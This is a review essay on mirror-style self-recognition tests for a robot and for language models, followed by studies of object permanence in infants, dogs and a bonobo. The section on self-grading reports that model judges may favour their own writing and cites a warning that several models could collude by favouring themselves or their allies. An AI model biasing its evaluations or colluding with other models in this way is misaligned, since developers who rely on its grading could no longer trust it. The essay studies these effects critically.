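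Some of the other results in the thesis do not fit well with the claim that self-recognition came from combining the senses. Identity scores rose from 3.27 to 3.78 when the researchers withheld data on position, speed and orientation, and to 3.59 when they withheld acceleration, although these readings tell a robot the most about its own movement. When the model received a full record of the past instead of a summary, it repeated its first answer hundreds of times whatever the new data showed. In one such test, it answered throughout that it was a living human.

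Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the grades and concluded that the system had to identify itself before it could understand how it moved. One robot's run is limited evidence for that conclusion. Each answer depended partly on the summary of the previous one, so the 657 observations were not independent, and the researchers chose which causal arrows to include in the model.

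The thesis reports 141 trials under the same conditions and presents one as representative. It concludes that such models show "emergent Self-Awareness", whereas the current version of the paper claims only self-recognition, as a necessary condition for a minimal sense of self. The experiment doesn't support even this weaker claim, because the model inferred what sort of machine could have produced a set of readings, which an engineer could also do from the log of a distant robot.

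To test for self-recognition, the researchers would need to give the model readings from two robots and ask which robot was its own. The model would have no good way to tell in the present design, because it never chose a movement whose effects it could look for in the data.

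## Language models asked to recognise their own text

Researchers and hobbyists have built several mirror tests in which a chatbot is shown text it has produced. A chatbot does not move and has no brow to mark, so they have each had to decide what should stand for the body, the mirror and the mark.

The mark is the hardest part of the mirror test to replace. Gallup's chimpanzees learned from the mirror that they had red dye on their brows, which they couldn't have found out otherwise. If a test has no equivalent, a model may be able to pass just by noticing that two pieces of text are alike.

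| Test | Body | Mirror | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The model's side of a conversation | A picture of the conversation | None |
| Authorship tests | Text the model wrote earlier | The same text among other writers' texts | None |
| Mirror-Window Game | The words the model produces during the game | An unlabelled copy of those words | An odd word that the model may choose to produce |
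| Altered text | The model's earlier replies | The record of the conversation | A change the experimenter makes to the replies |
| Concept injection | The model's internal activity | None | A pattern the experimenter adds to that activity |

### Screenshots of the conversation

In 2024 Josh Whiton posted a Twitter thread about testing chatbots that accept images. He sent each chatbot a screenshot of the conversation they were having and asked it to describe the picture. Most of the chatbots quickly recognised the conversation as their own, which Whiton described as passing the mirror test.

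*ChatGPT can learn indirect control*, a blog post inspired by the thread, reports a further test in which ChatGPT had to make certain words appear in the screenshots. ChatGPT could not edit the pictures, so it had to write the words in its reply, which the next screenshot would include. It succeeded after three images. This is a better test than describing a picture, because the model has to use the connection between its own output and the image.

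But according to a comment on *ChatGPT can learn indirect control*, the trick seemed to work only if the screenshot included the label "ChatGPT" next to the reply, so the model may have recognised its name rather than its words. The post's author then tried three times with only the message text. ChatGPT failed in one attempt. In another, it recognised the screenshots but produced the required words, the days of the week, by accident while explaining how to use an image editor. In the third, it understood the game. The label is therefore not always necessary, but three informal attempts are too few to show how often ChatGPT can succeed without it.

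In a more worrying result from the same discussion, someone sent ChatGPT screenshots from a parallel conversation, and it apparently misinterpreted those too. If a model treats any chat in a familiar format as its own, its success with screenshots of the current conversation is no evidence of self-recognition. Every screenshot test should therefore include screenshots from another conversation as a control, the equivalent of showing a chimpanzee another chimpanzee behind glass.

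In 2025 another hobbyist simplified the procedure by pasting a model's last reply back to it as plain text. Several models, including some of Anthropic's Claude models, remarked that they had just written it. Critics answered that a program of a few lines could detect a repeated message and print the same remark. Defenders can fairly reply that the ability arose differently, since the program would have been written for the purpose and nobody had trained the models for this task. However, the model only has to match the text to its original reply, which is still in the conversation and labelled as its own, while a chimpanzee that has never seen its face has nothing to compare the reflection with.

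### Picking out one's own writing

Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about whether models can recognise their own text without the original for comparison. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own writing. Davidson and colleagues had each model write questions whose answers should help it tell its own replies from those of other models. The model then had to pick out its own answer with no memory of having given it. Davidson and colleagues found no general or consistent self-recognition.

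The second task is very demanding because, to write a good question, a model has to predict how its answers will differ from those of other models, and its training data may contain little about them. One model asked for a count of the letter "e" in a sentence, presumably because it predicted that the other models would get it wrong. Failure might therefore reflect a lack of information about the other models as much as about itself.

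Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tried to settle the disagreement with a simpler design. They had ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The prompts covered creative writing, technical explanation and opinion essays. For every text, they then asked each model whether it had written the text, yes or no, and had it choose the author from a list of all ten models.

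A model that always answers "no" to the yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time, because it wrote only a tenth of the texts. The ten models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none did better than 90%. The lowest score was 11.4%, on the long texts. A model that claimed every text as its own would score 10%, and Gemini claimed most of the long texts. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text. In its reasoning, GPT-5 wrote that it was leaning towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea".

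Bai and colleagues treat scores below 90% as a failure of self-recognition, but a model with some ability to recognise its own text can score lower than that. Suppose a model labels 40% of its own texts and 20% of all other texts as its own, so that it is twice as likely to apply the label to a text it wrote. If it wrote 100 out of 1,000 texts, it classifies about 40 of those and 720 of the other 900 correctly. That gives a score of 76%, whereas labelling none of the texts as its own would give 90%.

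The researchers also calculated an F1 score, which gives no credit for correct denials:

F1 = 2 × correct claims ÷ (2 × correct claims + false claims + missed texts)

The imaginary model scores 80 ÷ (80 + 180 + 60) = 0.25. A model that claims every text as its own scores 0.18. All ten real models scored below 0.30, so the results rule out strong self-recognition but not an ability as weak as the imaginary model's. A more informative measure would compare how often each model claims its own texts with how often it claims other models' texts.

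The list task is less open to this objection. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and overall accuracy was 10.3% on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other. Only five models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for a long one. According to Bai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 always named itself, which would make it right about every text it wrote even if it recognised none of them.

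The models' wrong answers favoured GPT and Claude. On the long texts, 97.7% of all answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read often associated good writing with a few famous model families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because the text used the phrase "not merely", but Gemini had written it and used that phrase more than any other model.

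When the researchers asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models always named the right family, while GLM 4.5 called itself Claude half the time. A model can thus identify itself correctly and still be unable to connect that identity with its own writing. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have deliberately trained their models not to recognise themselves, in which case some of the denials would reflect training rather than inability.

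### Familiar style and self-grading

Even a model that does well on an authorship test may be responding to familiar style. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. When it writes, it mostly picks tokens that it considers probable, so its own writing tends to look predictable to it afterwards. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is:

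perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it))

The more predictable a text is to a model, the lower its perplexity. The perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half. A model could label every text with low perplexity as its own and often be right, with no idea of itself as an author. It would also mislabel the work of any model that wrote in a similar way.

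*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares perplexity with a more direct measure. The study compared human-written summaries of 8,192 news articles with summaries written by language models. A simple classifier using a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, could tell the two kinds of summary apart well, even when they were very short. The signal was present in nearly every layer after the first.

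So a model contains the information it would need to distinguish its summaries from human ones. But the researchers trained the classifier to find that information, and the model itself may not use it. Distinguishing a model's writing from a person's is also easier than distinguishing it from another model's, a task on which Bai and colleagues found little success. The classifier could be detecting machine-written text in general rather than the model's own.

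The distinction matters because developers often use language models to grade the output of language models. A model that gives its own answers higher marks will look better than it is. Bai and colleagues also warn that several models working together could collude if they learned to favour themselves or their allies.

They also argue that a model must recognise its own writing before it can prefer it, and that because recognition is so poor, familiar style is the likelier cause of the bias. The conclusion is plausible, but the premise is too strong, since a judge can prefer text that resembles its own without identifying who wrote it. Bias from self-recognition and bias from familiar style call for different remedies. Hiding the authors' names would not affect a preference for familiar style, whereas rewriting all the answers in one neutral style might reduce it. To tell the two explanations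 apart, researchers could give the judge texts by other models that are as predictable to it as its own. If style is the whole cause, the judge should favour those texts as much as its own.

### The Mirror-Window Game

The designers of the Mirror-Window Game, which dates from 2026, wanted a task in which a model could not rely on labels and would have to act in order to find itself. The game works as follows:

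1. The model produces one token, such as a word or symbol.
2. The program shows this token next to one from another source. The labels are "Source 1" and "Source 2", and each source keeps its label throughout the game.
3. The model sees both lists so far, but it has no record of which tokens it produced or of its earlier reasoning.
4. It either produces another token or guesses which source it is. It has one guess and at most 20 turns.

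The designers call the model's own list the mirror and the other list the window. Both lists appear in the part of the record that normally holds the model's replies, so the model cannot tell from their position which one it wrote. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time.

A player can make the task much easier by planning ahead. It can use marking, which means producing something unusual enough to recognise later as a deliberate sign, or message passing, which means spelling out a message to itself over several turns, such as "I'm", "the", "mirror". Both strategies require the player to anticipate what it will no longer know on the next turn. The designers consider them better evidence of self-awareness than a correct guess.

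Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on was nearly perfect at first. The designers then made the window harder to distinguish from the mirror:

| Source of the window's tokens | Opus 4.6 with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Various models asked for tokens of their choice, outside the game | Nearly perfect |
| Opus itself, asked in the same way | Succeeded |
| Opus's own tokens from earlier games, in random order | Succeeded |
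| A live model continuing the style of the game so far | Succeeded |
| A copy of the mirror's list except for the last one to three tokens | Chance level |
| Another copy of Opus playing the same game | Chance level |

Opus mostly succeeded by recognising its own taste in words. In one game it produced "Kaleidoscope", "Luminescence" and "Ephemeral", while the window showed "Cascade", "Harmony" and "Velvet". It guessed correctly on the seventh turn because it judged that it would choose the longer, more ornate words. When the window used Opus's own vocabulary in random order, Opus noticed that one list was more coherent, but without reasoning it could no longer pass the test. When the window copied nearly all of the mirror's list, the styles hardly differed, and Opus failed even with reasoning.

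Opus produced arbitrary, marker-like tokens in fewer than 10% of games. When the window was difficult, it seemed more accurate in those games than in others, but each condition had only four to 19 such tokens. In one game against a copying window, it wrote "Testing" and "Mirror", later interpreted them as deliberate signals and identified itself correctly. In another, it wrote "Defenestration" and "Quizzaciously", with the stated aim of being distinctive. A turn later, it rejected those words as too odd to be its own and chose the source that had produced "Ephemeral" and "Petrichor".

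OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning made this mistake regularly. It used strange tokens in more than 70% of games, including "zyzzyva", "zxqv9" and a mirror emoji, and its reasoning suggests that it meant them as markers. But its guesses were no better than chance, with or without them. In one game it produced "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", then reasoned that its natural choice would be something like "Nebula" or "Aurora" and guessed that it was the other source. It had planned to leave a mark but did not consider, when it came to guess, that it might have done so. (OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the exact reasoning of these models, so this account relies on edited versions.)

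No model tried message passing in any of the hundreds of games the designers read. The designers concluded that even the best models of the time failed, and connected the failure to a wider weakness in how models represent their own minds. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) reports such a weakness in a test of theory of mind, the ability to represent oneself and others as having knowledge, beliefs and intentions. Models might merely have learned to imitate this ability from the innumerable examples in their training data, so Ackerman relied on behaviour to test for the ability itself.

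The Mirror-Window Game is the only test here in which the model can put a mark on itself, but it is also much harder than Gallup's mirror test. According to Robert Mitchell, a chimpanzee passes Gallup's test by matching what it sees to what it feels. In the game, the model has no equivalent of feeling, because by the time it sees a token it has lost all record of producing it. It has to infer what it probably did from what it knows about itself. A person with severe amnesia might fail in the same way and still recognise their face in a mirror. Failure in the game is therefore stronger evidence of poor planning for one's own memory loss than of a lack of self-recognition.

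### Altering what the model wrote

Pascal (2026) argues in a June blog post, *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?*, that asking a model to identify its own text is the wrong approach. Drawing on Horowitz's experiment with dogs and their own altered scent, he suggests altering a chatbot's earlier replies, continuing the conversation without mentioning the change, and seeing whether the chatbot notices.

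He tried this informally with Google's Gemma 4 31B, the model that had trouble finishing the colour task. During a conversation about James Bond films, he edited the record after each reply so that every "g" became "sg" and "Goldfinger" became "sgoldfinsger". Gemma's reasoning did not mention the change until it was planning its third reply, when it noted odd spellings in its earlier messages and raised the possibility that they were deliberate. Its later reasoning settled on keeping the spelling for consistency, and Gemma then produced "sg" words without any editing.

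Nobody had asked Gemma to check its writing, which is an advantage over the authorship tests. The change to its earlier replies also serves as something like a mark. But the model reads those replies directly, so the mark is more like dye on a chimpanzee's wrist, which the animal can see without a mirror, than dye on its brow.

Pascal interprets the episode as a mismatch between how Gemma's output should look and how it did look, and notes that Gemma switched from "I" to "the model" when it inspected the errors and back to "I" when it adopted them. A simpler explanation is that Gemma can detect bad spelling. It would probably have detected the same errors in a message from the user, but Pascal did not report trying this. Horowitz included the equivalent control by giving her dogs the foreign scent alone. Gemma's later use of "sg" is also to be expected from a program that has learned to continue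 patterns in text.

A stricter version would replace some of the model's text with writing that is unlike its own but contains no mistakes, such as an equally fluent paragraph from another model. The experimenter would make the same changes to someone else's text and compare how often the model remarked on them in each. By the reasoning behind the Mirror-Window Game, even a positive result might only show that the model is familiar with its own style, or that it was trained to watch for users who falsely attribute text to it.

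### Planting a concept inside the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied whether models can notice changes to their internal activity as well as their text. He ran the experiments in 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey was looking for something closer to private self-awareness, which the mark test does not measure, though he does not claim that models have human-like self-awareness or experience.

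His method is concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of its activations for other words:

pattern for bread = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He then added this pattern, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while it was doing something else.

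One of Lindsey's experiments resembles Pascal's but has a much better control. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and on the next turn the model described it as an accident. When he repeated the trial but injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model could not have relied on the oddness of the word alone. It seems to have used some internal trace of what it had been about to write. That trace might only reflect how well the word fits what came before, which would be much less than remembering an intention.

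In his main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. He counted a success only if the model answered coherently, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already started talking about bread could infer from its own words that something was unusual, as any reader could.

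Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, a somewhat inflated figure because it comes from the layer and strength that worked best. Still, a model would almost never name the right concept by luck, because it has thousands of words to choose from. Neither Opus 4.1 nor any other publicly released Claude model gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also give none in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

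To check whether injections simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random patterns worked less well than real concepts. They had to be injected more strongly, and the model noticed only nine out of 100. The words it then named had no obvious relation to anything.

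The results also depended on whether the prompt explained the procedure. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one, but only two of its 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had noticed the concept. This resembles the steep drop in *MirrorBench* when the prompt no longer mentioned the mirror, although Opus 4.1 may have kept a little of the ability.

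Other researchers have since found a similar effect in models whose internals anyone can inspect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (March 2026) tested 821 concepts on a Qwen and a Llama model, and reports substantial detection with no false alarms in 30 control trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. As a further control, the researchers asked the model whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. An injection made the model less likely to answer "yes" to that question, but when the question was about the model itself, it often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no". This is hard to explain as a general bias towards agreement.

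However, the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently apples. Lindsey had seen something similar in versions of Claude trained to refuse less. The Claude Opus 4 version sometimes reported a thought when none had been injected, and "apple" was among its most common guesses. A model can apparently detect that something in its activity is unusual without identifying what it is, and then make up an answer. The equivalent in a mirror test would be a chimpanzee that knew it had a mark somewhere but reached for a random part of its body.

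Critics have also tried to make the question harder to pass through bias alone. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" as controls, and also shows the model several sentences and asks which one contains the injected thought. A general tendency to say yes would not help it choose the right sentence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses a two-option question similar to Lindsey's, but the model has to begin its answer with a number for yes or no, so it commits to an answer before naming any concept.

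Some evidence also suggests that models can detect more than their ordinary answers show. If an injection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.01% to 1%, the model will still answer "no" 99 times out of 100, and a researcher who reads only its answers will miss the hundredfold change. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looks for such changes in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what remained of that turn in its memory. They still found a change. They also cite a study in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

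Any single detection rate is hard to interpret because it depends on the prompt, and the effect of the prompt varies between models. *Latent Introspection* reports that giving Qwen a document about introspection improved its accuracy, but a similar document reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

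## Tests with hidden objects and hidden people in children and apes

Unlike mirror tests, hidden-object tests depend on what a subject still represents when it can no longer see it. In *The Construction Of Reality In The Child*, the Swiss psychologist Piaget (1954) described the sequence of tasks that most later work has followed. He watched his own children closely and gave them small problems with toys and covers. He concluded that babies build up the idea of a lasting object in six stages over roughly a year and a half, rather than starting out with it.

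| Stage | Approximate age | What the child does when something disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Birth to 4 months | Keeps looking towards the place where it vanished |
| 3 | 4 to 8 months | Looks down for a dropped toy and pulls out a half-covered one, but does not lift a cloth that hides the whole toy |
| 4 | 8 to 12 months | Lifts the cloth, but may search in the old place after the toy has moved |
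| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Searches in the last place where it saw the toy go |
| 6 | From 16 to 18 months | Finds the toy after a move it did not see |

Summaries differ on the exact ages. *Object Concept, Development of*, an encyclopedia article, puts the last stage at 18 to 24 months.

Before she was three months old, Piaget's daughter Jacqueline would follow her mother with her eyes and keep looking in the same direction after her mother had left. Piaget did not count this early behaviour as object permanence, because he thought the baby was only continuing an action. An older baby whose ball has rolled behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or grope behind it. To Piaget, trying several different actions to reach the same ball showed that the baby thought the ball was there regardless of what the baby did.

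### What each step adds

To lift the cloth, a child has to represent the toy as existing and being underneath. The next task shows that the child need not represent much about the place. The experimenter hides the toy at place A several times and lets the child find it, then hides it at place B while the child watches. Babies of 8 to 12 months often search at A again, which psychologists call the A-not-B error. A baby could have found the toy at A just by learning that toys turn up there. To find it at B, the baby has to represent where the toy is now and act on that instead of repeating what worked before.

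Piaget thought that babies who make this error still treat the object as part of their own action. In *Object Concept*, Johnson (2020) retells a story about one of Piaget's daughters, who saw her father in the garden when she was 15 months old. Asked where papa was, she pointed to his office window, as if there were one papa in the garden and another at the window.

Researchers have reproduced the A-not-B error hundreds of times but still disagree about its cause. Adele Diamond attributes it to weak short-term memory and difficulty holding back a practised reach. Linda Smith and her colleagues found that babies make the error even when there is no hidden toy, and concluded that it is not evidence of how babies represent objects. According to Lancaster University's *A-not-B task/error*, babies sometimes reach for A even when they can see the toy at B. A belief that hidden toys stop existing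 can hardly explain that mistake, so the error is poor evidence that a baby lacks object permanence.

In a visible displacement, the child sees the toy go into each hiding place in turn, and has to remember the latest place and ignore the earlier ones. An invisible displacement also requires an inference. In the standard version, the experimenter puts the toy in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the toy there and shows the child the empty container. The child never sees the toy behind the screen, so the child has to work out that it was moved in the container and left there. Swapping cups is a somewhat different problem, because the toy stays in its cup and a child can find it by watching that cup.

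### Baillargeon's drawbridge

All of Piaget's later tasks require a baby to search. To get a toy from under a cloth, the baby has to move the cloth so that it can grasp the toy. Piaget's own observations suggest that babies start to combine actions in this way at about nine months, which is also when they start to search. A younger baby might know where the toy is but be unable to combine the actions needed to get it.

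Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided this problem by measuring how long infants looked. Their method, violation of expectation, compares reactions to a possible event and an impossible one, and treats longer looking at the impossible event as a sign of surprise. (Researchers have since adapted it to video models, with prediction error in place of looking time.) The experiment went as follows:

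1. The infant watches a hinged wooden screen swing away from it through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge, until its looking time has fallen by half.
2. An experimenter puts a yellow box behind the screen. The infant can see the box until the rising screen hides it.
3. In the possible event, the screen stops when it reaches the box, after 120 degrees, and swings back.
4. In the impossible event, the screen continues through the full 180 degrees, then swings back to reveal the box, undamaged and in the same place.

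The experimenters created the illusion with a second, identical screen and a one-way mirror. The infant had already lost interest in the 180-degree swing, so if it forgot about the box once the box was out of sight, it should look longer at the new, shorter swing. If it represented the box as still there and solid, it should look longer at the impossible event.

The 21 infants were about five and a half months old on average, and they looked longer at the impossible event. They might have just liked the bigger movement, so the researchers tested another 22 infants with the box to one side of the screen, where both swings were possible. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked at it longer on the first pair of trials.

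Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the same method with younger infants. She used the term "fast habituators" for the younger ones who lost interest in the moving screen within six or seven trials. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

| Infants | Full 180-degree swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
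| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ months, box, fast habituators | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ months, box, slow habituators | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3½ months, repeat with a toy, fast habituators | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3½ months, repeat with a toy, slow habituators | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The result at four and a half months is clear, but the youngest infants showed no preference as a group. Among them, the effect appeared only when Baillargeon separated the fast habituators from the slow ones. Dividing a sample after seeing the data can easily produce a pattern by chance. However, she then tested 24 new infants with a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box, divided them by the same rule and found the same pattern. It is still unclear why the slow habituators differed. They were fussier during the test, so they may have been tired or bored.

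If Baillargeon's interpretation is right, some infants represent hidden objects more than five months before Piaget thought they did. Her results also conflict with his explanation that object permanence develops as babies learn to coordinate their actions, because infants of three and a half months can't yet coordinate actions in the way he had in mind. Baillargeon suggested that infants might be born with the idea of object permanence or learn it very quickly from watching objects and their own hands.

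Experiments with partly hidden objects suggest that at least some of this ability develops after birth. When a box hides the middle of a moving rod, newborns respond only to the parts they can see. Two-month-olds can perceive a single rod if the box is narrow enough, and four-month-olds treat the visible ends as parts of one rod.

### Surprise or familiarity?

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) argued in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* that infants could produce the drawbridge result without representing the box. Infants often prefer new things, but they may prefer to keep looking at a familiar one if they have not finished processing it. The impossible event contains the familiar 180-degree swing, so infants might look at it longer for that reason alone.

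They expressed the argument as a sum. *L* is an infant's general level of looking. *S* is the effect of a change in the screen's movement from the one the infant is used to, which they add if the movement has changed and subtract if it has not. *B* is the same for the presence of a box. *P* is the effect of impossibility, which they add for an impossible event and subtract for a possible one. After an infant has become used to the 180-degree swing without a box, its looking times should be:

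Possible event: *L* + *S* + *B* − *P*

Impossible event: *L* − *S* + *B* + *P*

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2*P* − 2*S*. This is positive if the infant is surprised, because *P* is then positive. It is also positive if *P* is zero and the infant prefers the familiar swing, because *S* is then negative. The main drawbridge result is therefore consistent with both explanations.

Bogartz and his co-authors therefore varied what the infants saw first, with 12 infants in each group. Some got used to the short swing that stopped at the box, so for them the impossible event contained the new movement and the difference should be 2*P* + 2*S*. Those used to the 180-degree swing without a box looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7. Those used to the short swing looked at the impossible event for 18.9 seconds and the possible one for 10.4. On average,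 both groups looked longer at the movement that was new to them.

The first group's test was close to a repeat of the 1985 experiment, but the difference went the other way and was not statistically significant. Averaging the differences for the two groups cancels *S* and leaves about 1.8 seconds for impossibility. When the researchers analyzed all the conditions, they found no reliable effect of impossibility. A third group watched the impossible event from the start and lost interest at least as quickly as the other groups did in their events, which is odd if infants find the impossible event surprising.

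Bogartz and colleagues' explanation of the original result depends on some infants preferring the familiar swing. They identified five such infants among the 12 in the first group, and these did look longer at the impossible event. But they sorted the infants partly by their looking times on the same trials, so this result was almost guaranteed. Their second experiment gives better evidence, because infants who saw the screen only three times before the test were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who saw it seven times.

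Baillargeon's best defence is her control group, which saw no box. A preference for the familiar swing should appear in that group too, but the control infants looked at the 180-degree swing for 1.1 seconds less than at the shorter one. Infants who saw the box looked at the 180-degree swing for 11.5 seconds longer. If both groups had the same preference for familiar movement, surprise accounts for the 12.6-second difference between them. But each group had only 12 infants, and groups that small could easily differ in what they prefer.

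The drawbridge experiments alone do not settle the dispute. Johnson cites dozens of related findings, as well as recordings of brain activity that suggest infants keep a representation of an object while it is out of sight. Infants also reach in the dark for an object they saw before the lights went out, though they could be finishing a movement they had already planned. Together, these findings make it likely that infants represent hidden objects before they search for them.

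The delay before infants start to search is harder to explain. Bogartz and his co-authors cite work from the late 1990s suggesting that difficulty in combining actions is probably not the whole reason. A representation strong enough to affect looking may be too weak to guide a search. If so, there may be no simple answer to whether a five-month-old has object permanence.

### Invisible displacement in apes and dogs

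Researchers have reported since the 1970s that great apes can solve invisible displacement tasks. The apes have more trouble when the experimenter moves the container to two boxes that are not next to each other. Some parrots and crows have reportedly solved these tasks too, while the evidence for monkeys is disputed and cats have consistently failed.

Dogs show how hard it can be to interpret a pass. Gagnon and Doré had reported that dogs could solve the standard problem, although with more mistakes than when they saw the toy go straight behind a screen. They followed up that report in *Search behavior of dogs (Canis familiaris) in invisible displacement problems* (1993). In 2004, Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf found that dogs' success depended on where the experimenter left the container at the end. *Invisible displacement understanding in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)* examined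 this cue together with the experimenter's position. When researchers removed such cues, the dogs no longer searched accurately.

A made-up example shows why a good score was not enough. Suppose a dog takes 12 trials with three cups and chooses correctly in eight. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is the sum, for *k* from 8 to 12, of:

C(12, *k*) × (⅓)^*k* × (⅔)^(12 − *k*)

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of 12. The total is 9,969 ÷ 531,441, or about 0.019, so the dog was probably not guessing. But suppose the experimenter put the empty container next to the right cup in eight trials and next to a wrong cup in the other four. A dog that always chose the cup next to the container would also score eight, without knowing where the toy was.

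The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by leaving the container next to each cup equally often, wherever the toy is. The container will then be next to the cup with the toy in only four of 12 trials.

| How the dog chooses | Expected score, container next to the right cup in 8 trials | Expected score, container next to the right cup in 4 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 4 | 4 |
| Takes the cup next to the container | 8 | 4 |
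| Infers where the toy is, with some errors | 8 | 8 |

The most informative trials are the eight in which the container is next to a wrong cup. A dog that chooses the cup next to the container gets none of these right, one that guesses gets two or three, and one that infers the toy's location gets five or six.

A dog that follows the container might still have object permanence because, as Voudouris and colleagues argued, the moving container may distract it from the hidden toy. Researchers have therefore tried simpler tasks. *What do dogs know about hidden objects?* describes one with a container at each end of a beam. The experimenter hides an object in one container and turns the beam 90 degrees. Dogs search accurately in this task. Neither container ends up where they saw the object go in, so they can't succeed by returning to that place.

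*Now You See It, Now You Don't*, a review of this research, concludes that dogs can understand invisible displacement and reports violation-of-expectation evidence for object permanence. The evidence that dogs represent hidden objects is fairly good. But a dog can solve the beam task by watching the right container, as a child can with swapped cups, so success does not show that the dog can infer a transfer it never saw.

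### Where Kanzi's caregivers were hiding

Apes in earlier studies had difficulty keeping track of two hidden objects at once. In *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, Carvajal and Krupenye (2025) tested whether a bonobo could keep track of two hidden people. The bonobo, Kanzi, was a 42-year-old male in Iowa who had taken part in research on ape language. He could point, use symbols and respond to spoken English, so he could answer much more directly than most apes.

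In the first experiment, two familiar caregivers each said "Hi, Kanzi" and stepped behind one of three tall barriers. A third person showed Kanzi a photograph of one caregiver for five seconds, put it away and asked where that caregiver was. Kanzi answered by pointing and got food if he was right.

In the second experiment, after the caregivers had hidden, they and the barriers moved sideways together. One barrier always ended up where another had been, so Kanzi could not rely on where he had last seen somebody.

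In the third, Kanzi did not see where the caregivers went, because a curtain hid them as they entered together and took their places behind two barriers. After the curtain opened, each said "Hi, Kanzi" while the questioner pointed to the barrier the voice was coming from. Kanzi then saw the photograph and heard both voices again. To find the right caregiver, he had to match the face in the photograph to a voice and a place.

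The last two experiments repeated the first two with a key and a spoon behind small barriers. There were 60 trials in each experiment.

| Experiment | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Caregivers hide in view | 35 | 20 |
| 2. Barriers then move | 33 | 20 |
| 3. Voices only, two barriers | 41 | 30 |
| 4. Key and spoon hidden in view | 25 | 20 |
| 5. Key and spoon, barriers then move | 31 | 20 |

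All the scores except the fourth were reliably better than guessing. Oddly, Kanzi did better with the objects when the barriers moved than when they stayed still. The researchers suggest that he needed more practice, since he had only two training sessions with the objects, compared with 18 with people.

Kanzi's mistakes show that he was good at knowing which barriers had people behind them, but much less reliable about who was where. In the first experiment, he pointed to a barrier with somebody behind it in 53 of 60 trials, while guessing would give 40. He chose the right caregiver in 35 of those 53 trials, or 66%, compared with 50% by guessing. In the second experiment, the corresponding figures were 51 and 33. Over both experiments, he chose the right caregiver in 68 of the 104 trials in which he pointed to an occupied barrier. Guessing would produce a result that far from half only about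 once in 400 attempts, so he did know something about who was where.

Kanzi's mistakes also help to rule out simpler strategies, such as keeping track of only one caregiver in each trial and guessing between the other two barriers when the photograph showed the other caregiver. With that strategy, all his mistakes would have been at the empty barrier, but only seven of his 25 mistakes in the first experiment were.

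A subtler strategy would be to remember the empty barrier and one caregiver, then infer where the other must be. The researchers expected this to work less well when the empty barrier was in the middle, because a central object is harder to ignore. They found no such effect, but 60 trials could easily miss a small one. The voice experiment is better evidence against this strategy. Kanzi found one caregiver in 25 of 30 trials but the other in only 16 of 30, about what guessing would give. With only two barriers, he could have worked out where the second caregiver was from the first one's voice, but he apparently did not. The evidence that he can match a voice to a face therefore comes from a single caregiver.

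The questioner knew where the caregivers were, so Kanzi could have picked up involuntary cues, as Clever Hans did. The questioner kept still and looked straight ahead while Kanzi chose, and a second person scored his pointing from short silent clips without knowing the right answers. A questioner who did not know the answer would have been a stronger control. However, cues from the questioner would not easily explain why Kanzi did well with one voice and badly with the other.

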